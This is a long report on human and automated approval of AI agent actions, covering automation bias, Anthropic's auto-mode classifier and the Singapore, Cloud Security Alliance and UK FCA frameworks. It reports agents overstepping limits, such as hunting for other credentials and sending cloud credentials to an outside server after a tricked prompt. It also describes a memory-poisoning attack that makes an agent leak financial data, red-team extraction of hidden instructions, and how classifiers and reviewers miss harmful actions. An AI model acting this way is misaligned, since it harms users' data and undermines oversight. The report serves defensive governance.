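Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. It causes errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem the system did not flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of experiments, many of them in simulated cockpits and control rooms. They found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Developers who supervise coding agents show a similar bias. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

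Approval fatigue, unlike automation bias, comes from the number of requests. A tired reviewer might not read the fortieth request, while a reviewer with automation bias might read the first one attentively and still accept it because the agent has been right so far. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue but can't be expected to eliminate automation bias. That may be why cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not help Yan's second group, since 18 prompts in one short session are probably too few to tire anyone.

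Hospitals have studied a similar problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and had reviewers judge a sample of the overrides. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the sampled allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether clinicians are using good judgement or dismissing alerts out of dangerous habit.

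Permission prompts probably strain attention more than drug alerts do. A drug alert appears when the software has found a possible problem, but a coding agent that asks before every command mostly asks about harmless ones. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

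Uninformative prompts also make review harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

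### How much harm gets through

Let *H* be the number of harmful actions an agent attempts, *r* the share of them that reach a reviewer, and *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches. If everything else goes ahead, the number of harmful actions missed is

*H(1 − rd)*

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, five of which are harmful. A person who reviews all of them and catches 40% of the harmful ones misses three. If a filter instead sends the person 40 actions, including four of the five harmful ones, and the person has time to catch 90% of those four, the expected number of harmful actions missed falls to 1.4.

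| Arrangement | *r* | *d* | Harmful actions missed, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviews all 1,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| A person reviews 40, and catches far more of what is harmful | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| A person reviews 40, no more effectively than before | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| A person reviews all 1,000, as well as Anthropic's testers did | 1 | 0.136 | 4.3 |

The numbers in the first three rows are only illustrative. The filter lets one harmful action through unseen, so selective review helps only if the reviewer catches enough of the rest to make up for it. With *r* at 0.8, the break-even catch rate is 50%. A company that cuts prompts without checking whether its reviewers have improved could end up worse off, as in the third row.

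The formula also weights all harmful actions equally. A company that cares more about a deleted database than a misnamed file should weight each action by the harm it would do, and make sure *r* is close to 1 for actions it could not recover from. It should also count the harmless actions that reviewers refuse. Yan's first group blocked the most unrequested actions but also refused about 6% of the actions the task needed.

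### What a weak checkpoint can hide

A checkpoint that catches 14% of dangerous actions can be worse than none, by the argument Ben Green makes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rest on the assumption that a person can catch an algorithm's errors. Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't, and concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise look too risky, point to the official who signs off each decision, and avoid asking whether the tool is fit for use. He would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit their case for public review.

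How convincing this is depends on whether a company would run the same agent with the same permissions without the checkpoint. If it would, even a poor reviewer prevents some harm. But if the promise of human approval is what persuades the company to give an agent access to its production systems, the checkpoint may increase the total harm, because *H* may rise by more than the reviewer removes. The experiments support Green's premise for people clicking through shell commands, but less so for short sessions with clear descriptions, in which Yan's participants blocked most of the unrequested actions. The EU's AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias.

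In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who nominally supervises an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. After both, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had left them poorly placed to respond.

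Permission prompts make this easy, because they record that a named person agreed. A developer who approves a destructive command at the end of a long session has made a mistake, but so has the company that sent fifty harmless prompts before it and described the fifty-first in code. An investigation that looks no further than the approval will probably end with developers being reminded to be careful, which Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests will not help much.

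### Making a checkpoint work

Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is a step a governance system can use, not a governance system in itself. A separate policy has to specify when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what the approval permits. They expect that without such a policy, there will be more requests than people can review. They also warn that an attacker could lead an agent to the approval step through a series of actions that each look innocent.

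Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a simple policy that works like the invoice agent's limits. Software blocks forbidden actions and allows low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The lists of forbidden and low-risk actions take work to maintain, and a dangerous action listed as low-risk by mistake never reaches the reviewer.

The approval requests that remain should describe an action's effects. "Permanently delete the production database and its backups" is much easier to judge than the command that would do it. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing more clearly whether an action is reversible, and letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single step. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. But clear wording has limits. Anthropic decided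 that office workers should not have to judge shell commands, so it ran the first version of Cowork in a sealed virtual machine that could reach only the folders its user had chosen.

Anthropic's experiment also suggests a way to measure *d*. A company can occasionally plant a harmful request that does nothing if approved, and record whether the reviewer refuses it. Airports already test baggage screeners by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images. Planted requests also make bad requests less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert, but they have to resemble real failures or reviewers will learn to spot them. The company can estimate *r* by examining a random sample of unreviewed actions.

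Override rates, meaning how often reviewers reject what an agent proposes, are easier to collect. A reviewer who has approved 2,000 requests in a row is worth investigating, and Singapore's framework advises organisations to audit whether their approvals remain effective. But the hospital evidence shows that the rate is hard to interpret until someone has judged a sample of the decisions. If a company sets a target for rejections, reviewers may reject more requests without reviewing them any better.

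Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, but the evidence on coding agents supports it. The argument does not apply to rare, irreversible actions, for which a company can afford a reviewer with time to investigate.

### Letting a second model approve

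Companies can also have another AI model handle routine approvals. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans starting August 14, 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

In Anthropic's description, the agent needs no approval to read files or edit them inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that only allows or blocks them. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, then a second stage reasons about those blocks and reverses many of the mistaken ones. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of earlier actions, which could contain an attacker's instructions. After a block, the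 agent looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic designed the classifier to block, among other behaviours, searching for other credentials after one fails, which is what the PocketOS agent did.

The main argument for auto mode is that fatigue does not affect it. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%, and did equally well in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a model graded the harm.

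The classifier did somewhat worse when Anthropic tested it on 52 cases in which Claude had gone too far during real work, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On ordinary traffic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. At these rates, it would miss about one of the five harmful actions in the earlier example and block about four of the 995 harmless ones.

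In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without intending to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It tests the checkers in Claude Code and its rivals Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, each with a defined set of permitted targets. A user who states which jobs the agent may cancel gives the checker something to compare the action with, much like the task grants that Wei and Xiong propose.

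Clearer consent prompts won't help if an attacker tricks the user into giving the agent harmful instructions. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but also told it to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concedes that a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes has nothing to detect when the user gives the instruction, so only limits on file access and network connections reliably help. Using one company's models as both agent and checker adds another risk, since both may miss the same problems.

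Adding a routine human click after the classifier would catch few of the commands it misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers had refused only six of those (about 5%). They had refused 15% of the commands it blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A specialist who saw only a few requests might do better, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

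An automated approver also can't be held accountable for its decisions. If it allows a deletion, no developer has approved that deletion, so nobody is as obvious to blame as the person in Elish's cases. But the blame could just as easily fall on whoever left the default setting on. A company that uses an automated approver should name a person responsible for its settings and the harmful actions it misses, and give that person the power to turn it off.

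## Two general frameworks, from Singapore and the Cloud Security Alliance

A company has to set an agent's access limits and approval rules together, since an agent that can do less harm needs less supervision. Two frameworks from early 2026 offer ways to do this in any industry. Under Singapore's framework, a company assesses each use of an agent and sets the agent's limits before deployment. Under the framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, every agent starts with read-only access and earns more authority in stages.

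### How Singapore's framework judges a use case

Singapore's digital ministry launched IMDA's framework on January 22, 2026, and described it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary. Version 1.5, released on May 20, includes changes based on comments from more than 60 companies.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore advises companies to first limit what an agent can do, then have people approve only the actions that matter most. Some tasks don't suit an agent at all, so a company uses ten factors to judge how likely a failure is and how bad it would be.

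| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' data, and may remember it between sessions |
| Access to outside systems | Impact | Uses internal tools | Sends data to other companies |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads data, or has a few fixed tools | Changes data, or controls a whole computer |
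| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails outsiders or agrees a sale |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Lists action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle policy on sharing data |
| Exposure to outside systems | Likelihood | Reads an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The company built the agent | A vendor discloses little about how it works |
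| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through fixed steps | Several agents hand work to each other |

IMDA lists outside systems twice because an agent can leak data to them and they can feed it malicious instructions. IMDA doesn't weight the factors or set a cut-off. Each company decides whether it can tolerate the risk that remains after its precautions, so a cautious bank could reject an agent that a start-up accepts.

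Dayos, a business-software company, contributed a case study with a more specific method. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For the next 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

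The first group looks riskier than Dayos suggests. An attacker who tricks the agent into resetting someone else's password could copy that person's files before the next audit, even though the password is easy to reset again. Granting an access request also gives someone new permissions, which sounds like the kind of change Dayos forbids and is an example of Parisel's gatekeeping problem.

### Limits on tools, data and identity

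IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. For example, a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the web. The system should enforce these limits, rather than instructions to the agent. If a process has fixed steps, the company should build them into the workflow instead of letting the agent plan its own.

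Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, ran a test that illustrates why it helps to withhold data from agents. They had an agent help with applications for social assistance and gave it some personal details that the applications did not need. In a significant number of cases, the agent included these details anyway, sometimes because it acted as if it had to use all the information it had. IMDA suggests giving the agent more specific instructions, but its own general advice implies that withholding the details would be safer.

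Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, does something similar with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may access, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total it may transfer. Salaries and bank account numbers stay in a protected area of the hardware, which does the calculations and blocks any action the credential doesn't cover. The agent sees only reference codes and the reasons for any errors, so a malicious instruction can't make it reveal somebody's salary.

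Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent responsible for it. The company should keep a central register of these identities, and its logs should show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Permissions should expire, and agents should not be able to pass them on. IMDA also advises that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have. This is only an upper limit, and Kiro's access was within that limit during the interruption at Amazon.

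Companies should test these limits as well as write them down. City Developments, a property company, had the consultancy Knovel log in to seven user accounts and try to get the company's agents to reveal data each account wasn't allowed to access. A tester using an account restricted to property data might gradually work up to asking about a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

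### Source-of-wealth memos at OCBC

Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private-banking arm, uses agents to draft source-of-wealth memos, which explain how a client made their money and help the bank guard against money laundering. The agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo that follows the bank's guidelines.

Each agent has a narrow job, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. The agents work only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they can't accept a client or make a credit or risk decision. Staff check the work after the agents have assessed the income documents, and designated reviewers approve the final memo.

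The early check is well placed, because a wrong income figure would otherwise carry through the whole memo. But an agent that makes no decisions can still influence them. For example, if the draft leaves out a suspicious payment, the reviewer may never look for it. IMDA doesn't report how often reviewers corrected the drafts or what they missed, so the case is more useful as an example of how to divide the work than as evidence of how well that approach performs.

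### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is harder to limit. It is an open-source personal assistant that people direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and much of its appeal comes from its broad access. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) explains that by default OpenClaw can open any file that the person who installed it can open, including files with stored credentials. In a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from any member. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity.

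IMDA advises companies not to use the open-source version for critical systems or sensitive data. For other work, they should run it on a separate device or cloud instance, and replace one agent that has broad access with several narrow ones, such as one for the calendar and one for coding. The agent should hold only placeholders for credentials, and a separate service should fetch the real ones from a vault and insert them into the agent's requests. If PocketOS had stored its tokens this way, its agent would have found no usable token in the file. The agent should also have no control over the off switch, the logs or the rules on outgoing connections.

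Splitting one agent into several can create the combinations that Parisel warns about, in which one agent reads data and another sends it out. Memory can create a similar combination within a single agent. In an example from the case study, an attacker plants two instructions in the agent's memory. The first tells it to gather all the relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks reasonable, but together they cause the agent to leak the data the next time someone asks for a report.

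IMDA recommends human approval for financial transactions, running code in production, deleting critical data and sending external messages on the company's behalf. The system should enforce the approval requirement, and companies should test that it does. A tester could ask the agent to "clean up the folder", check that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything, then refuse permission and see what it does.

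This case study mainly collects advice from organisations that had experimented with OpenClaw, such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It doesn't follow one deployment or measure results. It acknowledges that limiting access for safety can make a personal assistant less helpful, because the assistant needs broad access to do its job. The regulatory news service MLex, in *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026), interprets the case study as a sign of "emerging regulatory expectations", which gives companies a reason to follow the advice even though they don't have to.

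### Placing checkpoints and monitoring the approvers

IMDA suggests four grounds for requiring approval:

- The stakes are high, as when an agent edits sensitive data or makes a final decision in healthcare or law.
- Nobody can undo the action, as with permanent deletions, outgoing messages and payments.
- The agent's behaviour is unusual. It might choose a delivery route twice as long as the median, or open a database outside its job.
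- The user has asked to approve such actions, for example purchases above a certain price.

The company can write rules for most of these in advance. Unusual behaviour is harder to write rules for, because someone has to define what is normal, but including it could catch harmful actions that nobody thought to list.

Letting the reviewer edit a complicated plan may be better than offering only a yes or no. The company can require a written reason for approving or rejecting a high-risk action. If no reviewer is available, or no approval rule covers the action, the system should refuse it.

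In version 1.5, IMDA added advice to monitor how often reviewers reject or change what agents propose, and how quickly they respond. Reviewers who rarely do either may be rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate fatigue or automation bias. Companies can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from those of their colleagues.

Response times can reveal a problem that override rates leave ambiguous. Someone who approves a long contract in two seconds can't have read it, however good the agent is. Slow responses prove much less, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also wait before clicking, so it makes sense to combine response times with planted bad requests.

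One of the framework's examples of good oversight has a weakness. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Shell commands can do far more damage than most edits, so the more dangerous permission lasts longer. Tencent reduces this risk by monitoring for suspicious commands, and CodeBuddy can ask again even if the user has approved a similar command.

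### Dividing the duties

An agent may depend on a model developer, a platform provider, tool suppliers and a company that combines their work into a product. IMDA says the organisation deploying the agent, and the people overseeing it, remain accountable for what it does. It advises the deployer to cover security, performance and data protection in its contracts, and to ask for features such as separate agent identities and logs of tool calls, but it sets no fixed list of duties for suppliers. If a vendor can't provide these features, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent a narrower task.

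Inside the deploying organisation, senior managers decide what agents may be used for and which data they can access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people how to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users have to follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

For least privilege, it makes sense to assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the system:

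- The agent's developer should tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent permanently, and build in checks that run before each tool call.
- The deployer should decide which actions need fresh authorisation in its own business, and make sure that the agent doesn't have excessive access to the machine it runs on.
- The cloud platform should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network.

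A company that sells a finished agent and runs it on its own systems should enforce the isolation itself. With an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, the deployer has to do much more of the work. But a deployer can only use the controls that its suppliers offer, as the dispute over Railway's tokens showed.

### An agent that earns its authority

Josh Woodruff, founder of the consultancy MassiveScale.AI, presents the other framework in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance has since agreed to take over its stewardship through a new foundation, with Woodruff still leading its development. The framework applies zero trust, the security principle that no user or system should get access without continual verification, wherever it is on the network. A company has to answer five questions about each agent:

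- "Who are you?" The agent needs a unique identity, an owner and a documented purpose.
- "What are you doing?" The company logs every action and looks for departures from the agent's normal behaviour.
- "What are you eating? What are you serving?" Software checks the data going into the agent and what comes out, for example for malicious instructions or personal details.
- "Where can you go?" The company lists the permitted resources and actions, and caps the number of operations and the size of each transaction.
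- "What if you go rogue?" Someone must be able to stop the agent in under a second, end its sessions and, where possible, undo its actions.

Most of this overlaps with Singapore's advice. The main difference is that the agent moves through four levels, named after jobs.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum before promotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intern | Read data and report | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
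| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once approved | Approve every action | 4 weeks, with more than 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Act within set limits | Receive a notification afterwards | 8 weeks without a critical incident |
| Principal | Run its own area of work | Set strategy and decide unusual cases | No higher level |

The agent must pass five gates at each promotion: performance, security, business value, incident record and formal sign-off. The requirements rise with the level. To become a Senior, it needs accuracy above 95%, a penetration test (a simulated break-in by security specialists), and approval from its technical and business owners and the security team. A Principal needs accuracy above 99%, adversarial testing and the approval of a risk committee. Any significant incident triggers automatic demotion, and the agent can lose its authority in seconds,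 according to *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026).

AWS describes a similar scheme based on a score out of 100. An agent in the "trusted" tier, from 71 to 90, may change data while people review anomalies. An agent above 90 gets "full access", and people only audit its work afterwards. An agent moves up only if its score stays at least five points above the new tier's floor for a whole evaluation period, so it needs at least 76 to enter the trusted tier. It moves down as soon as its score falls below its current tier's floor. The five-point margin stops agents near a boundary from switching back and forth.

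Full access is hard to reconcile with least privilege. A good record suggests that an agent is reliable, which is a reason to remove some approvals, but it doesn't show that the agent's task requires more data or tools. A customer service agent with a good record still doesn't need access to payroll data. A company can expand an agent's decision scope as its record improves without expanding its action-space.

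### What a good record proves

If reviewers accept 97% of a Junior agent's recommendations, the Cloud Security Alliance counts this towards the agent's promotion, while IMDA warns that the reviewers may be rubber-stamping them.

Let *a* be the share of an agent's recommendations that are right and *d* the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject. If reviewers accept all the right ones, the acceptance rate is

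*1 − (1 − a)d*

An agent can therefore reach 95% acceptance because it is accurate or because its reviewers are inattentive. The table gives the lowest accuracy needed to reach 95% at three catch rates, two from the experiments on approval prompts and one invented for comparison.

| Reviewers | *d* | Lowest accuracy that gives 95% acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As attentive as Anthropic's testers | 0.136 | 63% |
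| As attentive as Yan's first group | 0.596 | 92% |
| Specialists with time to check | 0.9 | 94% |

Those experiments tested dangerous commands and unrequested actions, so their exact figures may not apply to ordinary mistakes. But the less attentive the reviewers are, the worse an agent can perform and still be promoted. To avoid this, a company could have someone decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's recommendations, then compare those decisions with the recommendations.

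Time without an incident is also a weak test unless the agent has taken many actions. If an agent has taken *n* similar, independent actions without a critical incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. An agent that issues 200 refunds a day completes 11,200 in eight weeks, which puts the limit at about one incident in 3,700 refunds. An agent that issues five a day completes only 280 and might still cause an incident every 93 refunds. A minimum number of actions would be a better condition than a minimum number of weeks. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing loosens review according to the number of patients.

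An agent's track record may also stop being relevant when the agent changes. If the vendor replaces the model, that record partly reflects the accuracy of a different system. IMDA lists model updates among the changes that may require a full review.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has instead expanded access to coding agents as safeguards became ready. It first gave the agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to MCP servers. Meanwhile, it set up central logging and a way to connect to approved servers from a sandbox. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies and will later extend it to contractors. The readiness of safeguards seems a sounder basis for expanding the agents' authority than how long they have been in use, although GovTech also used the first phase to learn from problems.

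### Both frameworks applied to refunds

Suppose an online shop wants its customer-service agent to issue refunds.

| Question | Singapore | Agentic Trust Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When can it issue its first refund? | Once the shop has assessed the risk, set limits and tested the agent | After at least two weeks of read-only work |
| Who approves the first refunds? | The shop decides which refunds need approval | A person approves every one |
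| When can it issue refunds alone? | From the start for small amounts, if the shop accepts the remaining risk | After at least six weeks, as a Senior, within set limits |
| Who must agree to that? | Whoever the shop makes responsible | The technical owner, the business owner and the security team |
| What happens after a serious error? | The shop can halt the agent, and reassesses its risks and limits | The agent is stopped and demoted |

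Under Singapore's framework, this agent is risky because it moves money, sees personal data and reads messages from strangers, some of whom want refunds they are not owed. The shop could reduce the risk with a tool that sends money only to the original payment method, never refunds more than the customer paid, and works only once per order. The shop could then require approval for refunds above £50 or for a customer's third refund in a month.

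IMDA's advice on whether small refunds need approval is not entirely consistent. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a checkpoint, but elsewhere describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. If the shop used OpenClaw, IMDA's case study would support requiring approval for every refund. IMDA also warns that a customer-service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger ones. The shop would have to test the two agents together to see what customers experience when the agents conflict.

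The Cloud Security Alliance lists refunds within limits as work for a Senior agent. Starting in stages would give the shop time to find obvious faults, but at 200 refunds a day, the Junior stage would require 5,600 approvals in four weeks. That could easily tire the reviewers whose decisions determine whether the agent gets promoted.

A more serious gap is that the framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. By then the agent has spent at least eight weeks giving refunds to people who can write anything to it. The framework does call for software that detects malicious instructions, but the shop needs to know whether that software works before the agent can spend money alone. A sensible shop would do adversarial testing before that point, keep the fixed limits at every level, and base promotion on refunds that someone has judged independently.

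### Evidence of adoption and effect

Neither IMDA nor the Cloud Security Alliance reports whether agents under its framework cause less harm than other agents. The results in Singapore's case studies are mostly about efficiency. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs by replacing its old ticketing system. Cyber Sierra, which sells compliance software, cut the time to complete a client's security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

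The main example for the Agentic Trust Framework is an unnamed healthcare IT team that adopted it after a near miss with an over-privileged automated workflow. The team's agent spent two weeks at the Intern level and then moved up to Junior, and people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The Cloud Security Alliance presents this as a success, but gives no incident rates and doesn't say how carefully the team checked the recommendations. The account ends before the agent could act alone, so it provides no evidence about the two higher levels.

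Woodruff reports that two organisations built versions of the framework within 30 days. One was a team at Microsoft, whose toolkit made over 7,000 decisions about 11 agents in 11 days, each in under a millisecond. That speed shows that the checks need not slow agents down, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were right. Yami of Berlin AI Labs, the other organisation, explains in *Implementing the Agentic Trust Framework* that the company built its own version because the framework came without running code.

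Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) rates its toolkit against the requirements for Senior agents. It counts all five requirements on monitoring behaviour as met, although two are only partly met. It also warns that it is a self-assessment, not an audit. A shop that used the toolkit for its refund agent would still have to check those two requirements itself.

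## Banks and insurers in the United Kingdom

The frameworks from Singapore and the Cloud Security Alliance give companies detailed but voluntary advice about agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks, insurers and other financial firms treat their customers, has written no rules specifically for agents. Its general rules still apply to agents, and it can fine a firm or ban a manager for breaking them.

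### Limiting agents with general rules

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the existing rules that UK regulators rely on. The most important for agents are the Consumer Duty, on how firms treat retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, on who is personally accountable. Others cover outsourcing, the management of risks from models, and operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep its important services running. Under these rules, each firm decides for itself which tools an agent may use and the amount above which a member of staff must approve an insurance claim, and it must be able to justify those limits.

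Suppose an insurer buys an agent from a software company to handle home-insurance claims. The agent reads the policy, the claim and the customer's photos, then works out a settlement.

| Question | What the FCA's rules require | What the insurer might decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the agent reach? | Controls that suit the risks | The policy and claim it is working on, and no other customer's file |
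| Which actions need sign-off? | No fixed list | Settlements above £1,000, and every refusal |
| Who gives it? | No fixed role | A trained claims handler |
| Before or after the act? | Either, if customers get good outcomes | Approval for large claims, a weekly sample of small ones |
| Who answers for the result? | The insurer, and the senior manager responsible for claims | The insurer can't pass this responsibility to its supplier |

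Only the last answer is fixed. Other laws add requirements, including data protection law on automated decisions.

The existing rules covered agents as soon as the first firm deployed one, but firms can't easily tell how much control is enough. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins reports that firms welcomed the absence of AI-specific rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations. At the start of 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

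The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry, and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems. The examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that by the end of November the FCA was also telling firms that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

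The examples help firms apply existing rules and don't create new ones. But a firm that does what the FCA calls poor practice will probably find its choices hard to defend. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny, and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Insurers use AI in many departments, and Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argues in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that each use needs its own controls. For example, an agent that drafts internal reports doesn't need the same checks as one that settles claims.

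### Control in real time and under stress

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, applies to regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), regulated firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and in stress situations.

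Real-time control means that the firm can intervene while the agent is working, which a monthly audit of the claims agent would not allow. The insurer could limit the total that the agent pays out each hour, set an alert for a sudden change in the average settlement, and let a duty manager pause the agent. The FCA sets no deadline for stopping an agent, but the Agentic Trust Framework requires someone to be able to do it in under a second.

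A period of stress can overwhelm a checkpoint that normally works well. Suppose the insurer has 20 claims handlers, who each spend seven hours a day reviewing the agent's referrals. With 600 referrals a day, they have 14 minutes for each. If a storm raises referrals to 4,200 a day, they have two minutes for each, and approval fatigue becomes much more likely. It would be safer for the insurer to decide before the storm which claims can wait, where extra handlers will come from, and who may change the agent's limit. Otherwise, it may be tempted to clear the queue by raising the limit from £1,000 to £5,000.

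Firms also have to consider whether their suppliers' systems would keep working. If the software company's service fails during the storm, the handlers have to work through the claims without an agent, so they need to remember how to do that.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare to deal with customers' own AI agents. A firm has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA's separate guidance for consumers sets out ways to authorise an agent, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

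### The senior manager's responsibility

The Senior Managers Regime makes named people accountable for particular parts of a firm. The firm needs regulatory approval to appoint them, and a Statement of Responsibilities sets out what each one is accountable for. The FCA can take action against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the breach happened in that manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The burden of proof is on the FCA.

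Suppose the software company updates the claims agent's model, and the new version misreads a clause about burst pipes. Over three weeks, it underpays 2,000 customers by an average of £300. Each settlement is below £1,000, so no handler sees it before payment. The insurer owes those customers £600,000 in total. It may be able to recover the money from its supplier under their contract, but it is still accountable to its customers and the FCA.

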